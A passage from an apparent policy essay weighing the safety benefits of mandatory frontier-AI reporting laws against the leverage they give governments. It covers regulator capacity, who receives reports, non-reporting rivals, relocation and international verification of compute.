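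If the regulator has no power to act and follows up only 8% of the relevant reports instead of 40%, p falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. Officials could still warn software maintainers or persuade a company to wait, so the benefit isn't zero. But the government as a whole gains leverage from the reports, because the tax office and the army don't need the regulator's permission to act.

A regulator can also have legal powers but be too weak to use them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 analysis, points out that the bill creates the new under secretary's post in a single line of definitions. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, but the new version has neither. The office would still have to write several major rules within 180 days. A legislature in this position would do better to fund the office first and start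 collecting reports once it has staff who can read them.

The safety benefit may still outweigh the added leverage when the executive already uses threats, because q measures only the abuse that the reports add. An administration that can blacklist a company or block its exports may have little use for another source of leverage. The added danger is greatest for a chip inventory and much lower for a minimal notice.

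The answer also depends on who receives the reports. According to Stan, President Trump's AI task force has asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Michael is also an under secretary at the Defense Department, which threatened Anthropic earlier in the year. The system may work well for incidents, but if the task force expanded it to cover training plans and chip inventories, companies would be giving safety information to the department most likely to want their computing power.

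Companies might respond by reporting less accurately, as firms that fear expropriation tend to do, and this would also reduce the safety benefit. For this kind of government, a civilian agency and a minimal notice seem worth having, but a full inventory probably isn't.

### When rivals don't report

A regulator can't learn from its own country's reporting law about a model that a company is secretly training abroad. Suppose the 0.2% in the first example assumed that every frontier developer in the world reported. If only one country's developers report, and they account for 80% of the danger, the benefit falls from 2 to 1.6. The harm from the added leverage over those developers stays at 1.6 whether or not foreign companies report, so the benefit only equals the harm. If those developers accounted for less than 80% of the danger, the law would do more harm than good.

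President Trump's argument about China concerns speed, and it is stronger against later rules than against reporting. Writing a report takes some staff time but no chips. Delays would come if a regulator postponed a release or interrupted a training run, and a government can consider foreign competition when it makes each of those decisions. Leaks are a more direct risk of reporting. MIRI wanted the government to protect the most sensitive details of training methods as carefully as weapons designs, and a law that doesn't require companies to report those details avoids the problem.

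Companies could also move abroad, though probably not just to avoid reporting. Freshfields had not seen similar defence surveys materially affect where companies located. The 2024 proposal applied to any company organised under American law, so moving a cluster overseas would not have been enough to avoid it.

Confidential reports to the US government would not reassure China, or vice versa. A government that wanted its rivals to limit their training would need evidence that both sides could check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. It also warns that compute is contested, because some countries already restrict exports of the hardware. A country under such restrictions has a reason to hide its chips, since its rivals could use an accurate inventory to find gaps in their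 export controls.
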